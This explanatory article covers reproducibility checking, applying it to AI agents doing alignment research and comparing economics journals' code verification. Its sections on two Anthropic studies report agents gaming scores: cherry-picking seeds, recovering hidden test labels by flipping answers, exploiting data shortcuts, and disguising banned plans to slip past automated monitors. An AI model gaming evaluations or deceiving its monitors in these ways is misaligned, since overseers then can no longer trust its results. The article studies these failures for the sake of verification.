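# Reproducibility verification for alignment research produced by AI agents

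## What it means to verify a research result

In reproducibility verification, someone other than the author checks a research result, usually by running the original code on the original data and comparing the output with the published numbers. The practice developed in fields whose results come from long computer programs. In the early 1990s, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout began to argue that researchers should routinely share their code and data, because a small programming error can seriously distort a finding. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the US National Academies, traces the "reproducible research movement" to him. Several economics journals now have staff who rerun authors' programs before a paper appears.

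Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it is experimental, and some produces training methods. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making AI agents less deceptive. Small language models are trained as agents alongside a monitor, a second model that reads everything the agent did and looks for deception. A fixed verifier checks each accusation, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. On a role-playing test, the method outperformed the strongest competing method by 26.0% at reducing deception.

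Other alignment research measures how models behave, including their sycophancy, which is the tendency to give way to a user instead of holding to their own answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed a question, the model's answer and one scripted line of pushback, then asked again. They compared how often the answer changed with the pushback and with it deleted, over about 760,000 replays of eleven models. A reader of either paper sees a few percentages that depend on a lot of code, model output and scoring, and cannot tell from the text alone whether someone made a mistake in producing them.

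### One result, three tests

In an invented example, a team fine-tunes a small language model (trains it further on new examples) with a method meant to make it more honest. Before and after the training, the team gives the model 1,000 prompts that each supply a reason to lie. The deception score is the share of prompts on which the model contradicts what it states when asked neutrally. The score falls from 40% to 15%, and the team concludes that its method makes models less deceptive.

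The score in the invented example resembles the one from MASK, a real benchmark (a standard set of test items with a scoring rule) with over 1,500 examples in six categories. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), testers first elicit what the model believes, then pressure it to lie and look for a contradiction. Real changes in the score can be as large as the invented one. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adjusting a 70-billion-parameter model's internal activity as it wrote raised its share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%.

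To test computational reproducibility, a checker runs the team's own code on the team's own data and sees whether she gets 40% and 15%. She has to decide how far back to start. Rescoring the saved answers takes minutes, while repeating the training from the original model takes much longer but tests much more. In economics, Brodeur, Sung and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Assessing Reproducibility in Economics Using Standardized Crowd-sourced Analysis*. On their ten-point scale, a result that reruns only from already processed data can score 5, and one that reruns from the raw files scores 10. The checker also has to decide how large a difference to accept, since repeated training often gives slightly different models even with the same settings. Getting 15.4% instead of 15% is probably no cause for concern.

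If she gets 22%, something is wrong or missing. The cause could be a file, a software version, or a 15% that the team copied from a different run, so she does not yet know that the method fails. If she gets 15%, she knows that this code and these data produce the published number, but the number could still be wrong. A scoring script that counts every blank reply as honest will give the same misleadingly good figure each time it runs. Vilhuber, Son and colleagues (2022), who run such checks for the American Economic Association, write in *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* that replication packages "may be reproducible, but wrong".

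A result is robust if it holds under other reasonable choices in the analysis. Suppose that the original model answered every prompt, that the trained model refused 600 of the 1,000, and that the team counted refusals as honest. That choice is defensible because a refusal is not a lie, but another analyst might just as reasonably count only the prompts that the model answered. By that count, the trained model lied on 150 of 400 prompts, or 37.5%, compared with 40% before training, so almost all of the improvement came from refusals. The conclusion changes without any new data or the discovery of a bug. Other robustness checks include having a different model grade the answers and scoring each category of prompt separately.

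The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a systematic version of this test in the social and behavioural sciences. At least five independent analysts received the question and data from each of 100 papers, and each chose how to analyse the data.

Replication needs new evidence. A second team might write 1,000 fresh prompts, apply the method to another model, or repeat the training with a different random seed (the number that fixes chance elements such as the order of the training examples). Suppose the score falls only from 41% to 33% on fresh prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the chance selection of prompts can shift the score by about three percentage points either way, so the gap between 33% and the published 15% is too large for that to explain. The first team may still have made no error, because its method may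 have taught the model to recognise the style of the original prompts and to be honest when it meets that style.

Huang and Zhang's sycophancy study shows that a finding can depend on the test material. They used some pushback lines that assert the opposite answer and others that only challenge the model's answer. The model rankings from the two kinds of line were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of -0.01. For example, gpt-5-mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. Two careful teams that picked different wordings could therefore publish conflicting rankings of the same models, even though rerunning each team's code would reproduce its results exactly.

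### The same words in different fields

Researchers do not agree on what to call these tests. The National Academies found that some groups use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose journals and conferences award badges to papers that pass a review of their code and data, used to call a result "replicated" when a different team obtained it with the authors' own materials, and "reproduced" when that team built everything from scratch. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two terms to match usage elsewhere, so badges from 2019 and 2021 can use the same word for different tests.

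Other fields use these terms differently. Economists often call a new analysis of the same data a replication, as Brodeur and colleagues note. In machine learning, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report from a programme at the NeurIPS conference, reserves "replicable" for findings that hold with new data and the same analysis, and "generalisable" for those that hold when both change. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit organisation, has run "Reproducibility Projects" that collected new data. It acknowledges the confusion in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), which defines the three tests separately.

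From here on the words have fixed meanings, close to those of the National Academies and the Center for Open Science:

- Computational reproducibility: running the original code on the original data gives the reported results.
- Robustness: the finding survives reasonable changes to the analysis, on the same data.
- Replication: the finding holds when someone repeats the study with new data, models or runs.

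On this usage, retraining the invented model with the team's own seed tests reproducibility, and retraining it with a new seed is a small replication. The distinction matters because passing one test is weak evidence of passing another. The Center for Open Science reports that measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related across its large audit.

### What a replication package holds

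None of this checking can start without materials. A replication package is the set of code, data, software details and instructions that another person needs to rerun a study. The guiding idea in the AEA Data Editor's *Preparing your files for verification*, written for authors at the American Economic Association's journals, is "computational empathy": the people who run the package will have none of the author's setup, and perhaps not even the same operating system. The Data and Code Availability Standard, *DCAS v1.0*, which the association endorses, turns that idea into a list of requirements. For the deception study, a package in this spirit would hold:

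- a README file that explains how to get from the materials to each reported number, names the software and hardware required, and gives the expected run time;
- the data, which here means the training examples, the 1,000 prompts and the model's saved answers before and after training;
- the exact version of the original model, or directions for obtaining it;
- all the code, including the scripts that prepared the training examples and scored the answers, with every setting and random seed;
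- the name and version of any model that graded the answers, and the instructions it received;
- a licence that lets strangers run the code, and a plain statement of anything left out.

Economists' rules are strict about where data came from. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires authors to explain how an independent researcher could get the original data, under what conditions, and how much money and time that would take, even when the package already includes everything. WEAI, another economists' association, asks authors to explain what each file does and where the results will appear after the code runs.

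Small omissions can stop a rerun. Vilhuber and colleagues observe that authors often forget to list add-on software, without which the code fails on another machine, and that a significant part of the code is missing surprisingly often. Alignment experiments face a further difficulty if a commercial model graded the answers and its owner later withdraws it. Nobody can then repeat the grading, even if the package is otherwise complete. A checker could use the saved grades only to redo the arithmetic.

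### Checks before publication and audits after it

In pre-publication verification, a journal requires a paper's package to pass a check before it publishes the paper. A data editor oversees the check and can delay publication; the American Economic Association's data editor has run such checks since 2019. Checking at this stage gives the data editor leverage because the authors still want the journal to publish their paper. They also still remember the project and can correct a wrong number before anyone has relied on it. Vilhuber and colleagues point out that when a paper uses confidential data, which a journal can sometimes arrange to see privately, this may be the only chance anyone gets to run the check.

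In a replication audit, people other than the authors check papers that have already been published. The Center for Open Science's audit drew claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. An audit this large can cover journals that never asked for code, and it can estimate how often claims fail across a whole literature, which no single journal's checks can do. But auditors have to work with whatever materials the authors provide, and they cannot make anyone supply a missing file.

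Incentives can also create conflict between people who rerun a study and its original authors. Brodeur and colleagues write that reruns are easier to publish if they emphasise what went wrong, and that senior authors may use their standing to discourage the people doing them. They propose a shared platform where anyone, including students doing coursework, can record a rerun in a standard form.

### Why research agents raise the stakes

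A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes, runs and reports experiments with little human direction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that outperformed human researchers on the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, in runs of five agents lasting up to 48 hours. The agents produced 1,601 training methods. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme hosted the study, counts more than 150 attempts in a single run on deception. Chen and colleagues say this is far more than a person could inspect by rerunning.

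Testing many methods also makes the best result look better than it is. Suppose that 150 methods all leave the true deception rate at 20%, and that a team scores each one on its own draw of 200 prompts. The lowest score will typically be around 13% because of sampling error alone. If the team reports only that score, the method will appear to reduce deception when it doesn't, and a checker who rescores the saved answers will get exactly the same number. The checker could detect the error by testing the method on fresh prompts or by seeing a record of the other 149 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias when they compare the agents with human researchers, because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

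Readers of a human-written paper can usually judge it by more than its numbers. The author has a reputation to lose. She has probably worked on the experiment for months, long enough to notice when a result looks odd, and she can answer an email about why she dropped twelve prompts. These are weak signs of care, and bad papers often have them too, but they are weaker still for agents. Chen and colleagues' agents began every attempt in a fresh session, with only a memory file carried over from earlier ones. If someone asks afterwards why the agent dropped twelve prompts, the answer will be, at best, a later session's reading of the notes.

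Agents' work is easier to check in one respect, because their operators can save every command and output as the work happens. Few human researchers keep records nearly that detailed. Whether the record makes up for the missing author depends on its being complete and on someone reading it.

Verification by journals is an established practice, at least in economics, where the American Economic Association's team checked more than 1,000 articles in roughly its first two years. Some similar checks exist for alignment research by agents. Chen and colleagues had a second AI system compare each method's write-up with its code before training began, and reject any write-up that left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. However, that check was part of the same project that built the agents.

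Outside checking is less developed. The Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions in 2026, strongly encourages authors to share code and data but does not require it. If authors withhold materials, the reviewers should alert readers in their published abstract. The journal also declines, without review, unprincipled training techniques that authors judge mainly by performance, so it would probably not review an agent's report that a training recipe cut a deception score from 40% to 15%. There is still only a proposal for a data editor who could hold back such a report until an outsider has rerun the work.

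## How AI agents do alignment research and what records they leave

Anthropic ran two studies in 2026 in which AI agents, which it calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), worked on alignment problems for days at a time. In both studies, the agents thought of a training method, wrote the code, trained a model, received a score and tried again. In the April study, the agents worked under few rules and found several ways to cheat. For the August study, Anthropic added automated reviewers, fixed write-ups and tighter limits on what the agents could see.

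### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may have to supervise future AI systems that are more capable than they are. In April, Wen and colleagues gave their agents a small version of this problem. A small language model, the weak teacher, labels a set of examples and gets many of them wrong. A larger model, the strong student, has to learn the task from those labels. In the main experiment, the task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Both models were small enough that each training run took less than two hours.

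The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. The formula in *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research*, a summary of the study's code, amounts to:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

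Those two PGR values are the study's main result. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, each built on Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 agent-hours in total. Anthropic puts the cost of tokens and model training at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents started with the humans' code and had many more working hours, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to skill.

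Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and was assigned a different research direction to start from. The agents could post findings to a shared forum and upload copies of their code. When Wen and colleagues did not assign directions, the agents pursued the same few ideas and finished with a lower score.

The 0.97 needs careful interpretation because the agents could keep whatever raised their score on those particular test examples. The researchers removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, but they let the agents send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and returned a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to tune a method before they judge it on other data.

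The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, which were to judge whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best-scoring method worked on both tasks. The other worked on maths but failed on code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker on code.

In a test closer to real use, Wen and colleagues applied a method with a PGR of 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best version gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect their implementation was at fault, since they tried only one way of asking the model which reply it preferred. They may be right, but the study still has no evidence that its agents' methods improve a production model.

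### How the April agents gamed the score

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting how it is measured instead of doing the task. The April agents did this in several ways, none of which the authors had predicted.

The simplest method was to pick lucky random seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation.

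Agents also recovered hidden test labels through the scoring service. An agent submits a full set of predictions, then resubmits it with one answer switched from A to B. If the PGR rises, B is correct, and if it falls, A is. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Five labels make little difference on a large test set, but with unlimited submissions the same procedure would reveal every label.

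Other agents exploited shortcuts in the data. On the maths problems, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a question was often right. The coding solutions came from several language models, and the agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right. They also ran the code against tests they had written. A high PGR obtained this way is not evidence of learning from a weak teacher, because the agent has bypassed the teacher. Harder test problems did not expose the shortcuts, since the same patterns held there.

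When Wen and colleagues patched the environment, the agents found new ways to cheat. Limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers used the chat data for the main experiment partly because it was harder to exploit. They give examples of the cheating but do not report how often it happened or whether any of it contributed to the 0.97 result.

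### The August routine

The August study exists in two versions. In the later one, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe a system that put each attempt through a fixed sequence. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked at once on one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception, in a small open model. A run went as follows:

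1. Four other agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey, with a recipe for reproducing each method they found.
2. A research agent read the survey and the results so far, searched the web, and chose a method to try.
3. The agent described the method in a short paper that contained no results, and the system froze the text.
4. Automated monitors read the paper and the code, and approved or rejected the attempt.
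5. The approved code trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU).
6. A separate program scored the trained model on benchmarks whose test items the agent could not read.
7. The score, the paper and a snapshot of the code went to a forum and leaderboard that all five agents could see.

The scoring step prevents the label trick from April because agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not switch a single answer. The data for another benchmark, which the agents did not know about, was stored under a separate user account, and the operating system blocked the agents' account from reading it. The scoring program returned only overall scores.

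The agents' goal was to close the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. For a single benchmark where a perfect score is 1, the share closed is:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each (the nth root of the product of n shares). If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%, and if it closes none of the third gap, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not do well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the others.

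### Frozen write-ups and the monitor that reads them

The short paper, which Chen and colleagues call a mini-paper, covers the reasons for the method, at least five related works, the training objective, the data and the settings. It also declares which outside models the method uses and confirms that no benchmark data went into training. The system gives the text a permanent identifier before training starts and attaches the same text to the result afterwards, so an agent cannot invent a reason for a good score after seeing it, a restraint similar to registering a study plan in advance.

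One monitor reads the code for banned steps, such as training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. A second monitor compares the paper with the code, catches omitted details, and rejects the attempt if the code does something materially different from what the paper describes. The scoring program accepts only approved code, and the monitors have to review the code again after any edit by the agent.

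This is an unusually strict check on whether a paper describes what its authors did. The monitor reads the code but doesn't rerun it, so the check doesn't test computational reproducibility. Chen and colleagues also give no error rate for the check.

One published example suggests how much the monitor lets through. The later version of the study prints a lightly edited write-up of the best deception method. The write-up specifies the target model, the learning rate, the random seed and much else, but it describes the numbers of examples of each type, and how often some of them repeat, only as "fixed constants given in the submission", meaning the code. A reader with only the write-up would have to guess how to divide some 2,000 to 2,600 training examples among six types. The exact division may hardly matter, but the write-up reports no test that varies it.

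### What the agents achieved in August

The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking), with 82% for deception. Chen and colleagues then tested how well the improvements carried over. On the hidden benchmark, the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Gains also held when they used a selected method to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

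The researchers also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one AI model holds adversarial conversations with another and a judge model grades the result. The agents' methods did better than no training in almost every comparison. This is the best evidence in the study, because the researchers had not used Petri scores to choose the methods. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both held the conversations and judged them, so any blind spot in that model would affect every grade.

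Two smaller experiments suggest that a higher leaderboard score does not always mean better results on other tests. When agents worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) with only one benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the agents had not worked on, it closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%. For deception, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the full leaderboard on Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The audit showed no benefit from moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top, although Chen and colleagues checked too few methods to be sure.

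For comparison, 28 paid human alignment researchers proposed methods, with up to eight hours per idea and no chance to revise after seeing a score. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. At $4 an hour, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding GPUs. The April figure of $22 an hour included training, so comparing it with the $4 figure does not show that agents became five times cheaper.

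Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for it. The best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more promising than April's half-point result, but the audit measured only ten kinds of misbehaviour.

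### How the claims changed between versions

The first version of the August study, a PDF on Anthropic's website, has the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures, those that researchers already know how to measure. Other changes go in the same direction:

| Subject | Original PDF | Later version |
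|---|---|---|
| Effect on general ability | "preserving general capability" | "largely preserving general capability" |
| What decides whether a fix works | "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" | "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" |
| What the human researchers produced | "methods" | "one-shot methods" |

The web page for the study falls between the two. There, Chen and colleagues kept the original title but already wrote "largely preserving".

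The new wording about general ability better fits the data, which were already in the original PDF. The system rejected a method only if its score on a test of knowledge, maths or instruction-following fell clearly below the untrained model's. Because each test had a few hundred questions, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 percentage points to count. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues state in the PDF's appendix that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged. Anthropic's summary of the study still describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities".

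The later version was only partly revised. It still says that agents "reliably" improve their scores on every kind of misbehaviour, and the headline results did not change.

The PDF and the later version list different jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The PDF lists persona and PAIR attacks from a collection called JailbreakBench, while the later version lists PAIR and GCG-transfer attacks. The change may only correct a label, but anyone rerunning the work would need to know which attacks produced the published scores.

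### Cheating in August, and who confirmed it

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, commands, outputs and submissions. After each run, an automated monitor used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every trajectory in pieces and rate each piece from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (a cheat that the agent carried out). A trajectory was flagged if any piece was rated 4 or more, even if the attempt to cheat had failed. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each flagged trajectory in full to decide whether the agent had cheated.

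Chen and colleagues report cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In 10, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to evade the monitor. In 8, it tried to disguise a banned plan so that the reviewer would approve it. Some cases belong to more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none is among the methods the study reports as its best.

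Careful researchers train or score the same method again to measure noise, but doing so becomes cheating when an agent keeps the best score and ignores the rest. One agent that resubmitted its work made its motive plain in its reasoning, writing, "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The same behavior would be harder to classify if the agent hadn't explained itself.

Claude models did the research, approved the code, flagged the suspicious trajectories and confirmed the flags, and Chen and colleagues report no check by a person. Their 2.4% could therefore be too high, if Opus 4.8 misclassified honest work as cheating, or too low, if the monitors missed cheating. They do not say how many flags Opus 4.8 overturned, so readers cannot estimate the first monitor's false-alarm rate. Opus 4.8 also powered the research agents, so it might misclassify a trick as legitimate both when doing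 the research and when reviewing it.

Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. This argument is reasonable for Opus 4.8, but the company warns that it may not hold for later models. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Human readers could narrow the uncertainty by reading a random sample of the unflagged trajectories. If they read 300 and found no cheating, they could be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the unflagged trajectories, or about 16, contained cheating that the monitor had missed.

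### Which records exist and what an outsider could rerun

In April, the system stored the forum and code snapshots outside the sandboxes so that agents could not delete them by accident. Wen and colleagues point out that agents record every negative result and dead end by default, which could save later researchers from repeating them. The releases that the two teams describe include much less of this material.

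| Record | What it would let an outsider check | April release | August release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research system, data and benchmarks | Whether the basic set-up and human baselines rerun | Sandbox, datasets and baselines | Code and benchmarks |
| Code snapshots of the agents' methods | Whether a method gives its reported score | Pseudocode for five methods | Not mentioned |
| Frozen write-ups | Whether the paper matches the code | Not part of the study | One near-complete, one abridged |
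| Scores | How the winner compares with all other attempts | Charts | Charts and summary figures |
| Trajectories | Whether agents cheated, and how often | Descriptions of cheating | Short quotations |
| Failed attempts | How many methods the agents tried and dropped | Charts | Charts and shares by technique |

The gaps matter most for provenance, the traceable link from a reported number to the run that produced it. In the original August PDF, for example, the method counts in the progress charts for the ten runs add up to 1,660, not 1,601. Most of the difference comes from power seeking, which has 162 methods in the progress chart and 125 in a chart of training techniques. The explanation may be innocent, such as repeat scorings that only one chart includes. An outsider with the full list of runs could settle the question in minutes.

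An outsider could rerun parts of both studies. The April study's human baselines use open models and released data, so a checker with a suitable GPU could test their score of 0.23. The top method's score of 0.97 is harder to test because a checker would need the method's code. Five methods have published pseudocode, but the best of them scored 0.93, so the top method is not among them.

For August, the deception write-up has enough detail to attempt a replication on an open model, which would take about half an hour of training. But it omits some constants, and a checker who had to guess them could not tell whether a different score came from her guesses or from a problem in the original. With the saved code, she could rerun the method exactly. Retraining all 1,601 methods would take only about 800 GPU-hours, so people to examine the results are scarcer than compute.

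The agents' search is harder to repeat, because new agents would probably propose different methods even with the same system and models. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the August system to see which ones mattered, results varied more between repeat runs of the same set-up than between set-ups. A fair test would need many runs to measure how often agents find a method that works. Some of the larger experiments would also be expensive to repeat. For each of two open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, twelve agents worked for a week with eight GPUs each, or about 16,000 GPU-hours per model.

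Only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, can rerun the tests that bear most directly on real systems. April's half-point gain came from Anthropic's production training system, and August's 65% came from an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8.

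## How journals check code and data before publication

Before a paper appears in one of the American Economic Association's (AEA's) journals, the association's data editor, Lars Vilhuber, usually has a team at Cornell University rerun the code. Anthropic, by contrast, could publish both of its studies without anyone outside the company rerunning them.

### From conditional acceptance to the rerun

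Journals check code and data after referees have read the paper and a coeditor has conditionally accepted it. At the American Economic Review, every conditionally accepted paper goes to the AEA Data Editor. The authors upload their package to a repository and send the journal a form about their code and data. The data editor starts the check only when the editorial office has everything.

The American Economic Association last revised its data and code policy in February 2026. Authors must supply the programs that turn raw data into the data they analysed, even if they cannot publish the raw data. They generally cannot offer data "upon request" if they would be the ones deciding who gets access.

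The economist Arthur Seibold reports that the *American Economic Review* conditionally accepted one of his papers in June 2020 and that he submitted the replication package in August. His preparation included a week at the German State Pension Fund to rerun the whole analysis. He found one small error in his results and told the editor before anyone had checked the package. Some of the benefit of verification probably comes from authors rerunning their own analyses because they expect a check.

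A student, usually an undergraduate, does the checking. The LDI Replication Lab's *AEA Jira workflow*, which the Cornell team follows, gives each manuscript one folder that preserves every version of the authors' code and every report on it. The student first reads the README and looks up each data source. The AEA Data Editor's report template, *Validation and Replication results*, has boxes for whether the package includes the data, whether the link works, and whether the authors explain how to get access.

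She then reads the code without running it and lists every figure, every table, and every number that appears only in the text, along with the program and line that produce each one. The list records part of each number's provenance and reveals, before anyone spends time on a rerun, any table that no program produces.

Next, she follows the README on one of the lab's machines. If the code stops because of a missing add-on or a misspelt file name, she fixes it and records the error message and the fix. The data editor at WEAI says that packages often run only on the author's computer, for instance because a script points to a folder that exists only there. After the last fix, the AEA's checker runs everything again from the start, in case the code worked only because of files left over from an earlier attempt.

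The AEA's checkers make sure that the package contains the scripts that collected data for a survey or an experiment, but do not run them. If a model's saved answers count as data, a similar check of alignment research would rescore the answers without repeating the training that produced the model. Anyone who adapts the AEA's rules to alignment papers would have to say whether training counts as data collection and so need not be rerun.

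### What counts as a match

The student compares each table and figure with the paper. The LDI Replication Lab's *Writing Report* tells trainees that this may involve "squinting" at images, and that they must report every difference, even a minor one. The data editor writes the summary that tells the authors what to fix.

The report also classifies the rerun, mainly by counting. A full reproduction can include a few seemingly insignificant differences and code that the student had to repair. In a partial reproduction, more than 25% of the programs or numbers differ. The rerun fails if less than 25% of the numbers are reproduced. The template sets no tolerance for a single number, so someone has to judge whether 0.31 is close enough to 0.30.

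A count of matching numbers can hide a serious error. Suppose the invented deception study from the first section reports 60 numbers, and a rerun matches all but the main result, giving a deception score of 22% instead of 15%. By the count, this is a full reproduction with a minor issue. The AEA avoids that conclusion because the data editor decides separately about the paper, based on whether a difference could change its findings.

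Checkers can also make mistakes. In *The reliability of replications* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2025), 85 teams redid one study of immigration and policy preferences. Teams that received the original code agreed with the published results on direction and statistical significance, a fairly loose standard, 95.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for teams that received only a description of the method. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the authors for an explanation before concluding that they made an error.

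Alignment experiments that involve training would need a looser rule for matching results than most economics papers, since a second training run rarely gives an identical model. The checker should set the tolerance before the rerun, because afterwards everyone knows which tolerance would give a pass.

### Report, repair and release

The team does not contact the authors while it works, according to the AEA Data Editor's *What to expect next*. They receive a report at the end with one of four decisions, which the AEA Data Editor's *Guidance on testing replicability of code* sets out:

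| Decision | What the check found | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | No changes needed | The paper goes to copy-editing |
| Accept with changes | Small faults, such as a fixable bug or slight differences in a few table cells | The authors update the package and correct the proofs |
| Conditional accept | Major departures from the data and code policy | The authors repair the package and resubmit with a detailed letter, and the data editor checks again |
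| Revise and resubmit | Faults that might change the journal editor's decision, such as numbers that alter the conclusions | The data editor and the journal editor work out a remedy with the authors |

In the last case, the paper could go back to its referees, but the data editor writes that this has never happened. Either the check rarely overturns a main finding, or editors settle such cases without the referees.

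A second round is often shorter than the first. Under the LDI Replication Lab's *AEA* instructions for revised packages, the student will probably rerun the code if the first report required code changes or found differences in the results. The student does not need to rerun it if the authors only had to add citations or improve the README. Authors who change the paper itself must explain how it differs from the version the editor accepted and how the changes affect the key estimates.

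In one such round, the data editor asked Seibold for changes in October 2020 because the package lacked some required elements. The journal accepted the paper in December.

Once the data editor approves, the paper becomes "forthcoming" and goes to copy-editing. The association releases the package as soon as it is complete, which may be before the paper is published. The released package is the version of record, and authors who want to correct it must follow a separate policy on revisions, so later readers can be fairly sure they are running the code the team approved.

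### When nobody can run everything

The American Economic Association promises to run code "within reasonable limits of time and computing resources". Those limits exclude computations that would take weeks on the best machines or require computing time that costs more than a trivial amount. If its team cannot run the code, a student inspects it by eye and may test whether the instructions for obtaining the data are correct. Seibold's paper received only this kind of manual check because his data were confidential.

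The data editor can also ask an outsider with the necessary data, software or computing power to verify the results. The AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* bars anyone who took part in the research from this role and requires the outsider to disclose conflicts of interest. The outsider must work from the README alone, without obtaining code or instructions from the author, and must report any help the author gives.

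If no one can run the code, the journal's editor decides whether to publish anyway. Publication in an AEA journal is therefore good evidence that somebody checked the package, but it does not guarantee that anyone reran the code.

Much of the August alignment study would fall within the AEA's limits, since a checker could retrain the best method for each kind of misbehaviour in a working day. The week-long experiments on larger models would far exceed those limits, but a checker could read the code, rescore the saved outputs and repeat a few training runs.

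### Who does the work, and how much of it

The AEA Data Editor has received 2,791 manuscripts and issued 4,470 reports since checking began in September 2019, or about 1.6 reports per manuscript. If every manuscript has had at least one report, at most about 60% have had a second. The share of authors who had to change something may be higher, because small repairs do not require a new report. The team now handles about 400 articles a year, and most papers go through no more than two rounds.

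The lab has employed 201 undergraduates, with help from seven graduate students and three pre-doctoral researchers. It recruits a new group every four months and trains each student for about 20 hours. Some have no connection to economics, but they can do the job because it consists mostly of following instructions and recording what happens, and a specialist has already judged whether the paper's method makes sense. The work depends on one association's money, and the data editor expects the association to cut his budget.

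*Process Data from Reproducibility Service* (Vilhuber, 2025) describes a log of the lab's work for the year to November 2025, covering about 550 manuscripts and 56 lab members. The manuscript count exceeds 400, possibly because the log includes the short conference papers that receive only a cursory review. Vilhuber's team releases an anonymised version that gives each case's opening and closing dates, its outcome, and the reasons any rerun fell short, so outsiders can calculate turnaround times. Seibold's package took four months from submission to final acceptance, including the time he spent on repairs, but the lab was then barely a year old.

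### Archives, certificates and badges

In 2015, the *American Journal of Political Science* began sending packages to the Odum Institute, a social science research centre and data archive at the University of North Carolina. The institute's staff checked whether the files were complete and well documented, ran the code, and compared the output with the paper. The authors had to fix any mismatch before the journal would publish the paper. The process was similar to the AEA's, but the journal relied on the institute's staff and did not have to build its own lab.

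The French certification agency cascad reruns a paper's code and issues a certificate that rates how closely the results match those in the paper. Researchers can request a certificate before submitting the paper to any journal. The AEA sometimes sends papers with restricted data to cascad, as the AEA Data Editor's *Requesting External Reports* describes, and attaches the resulting report to its own.

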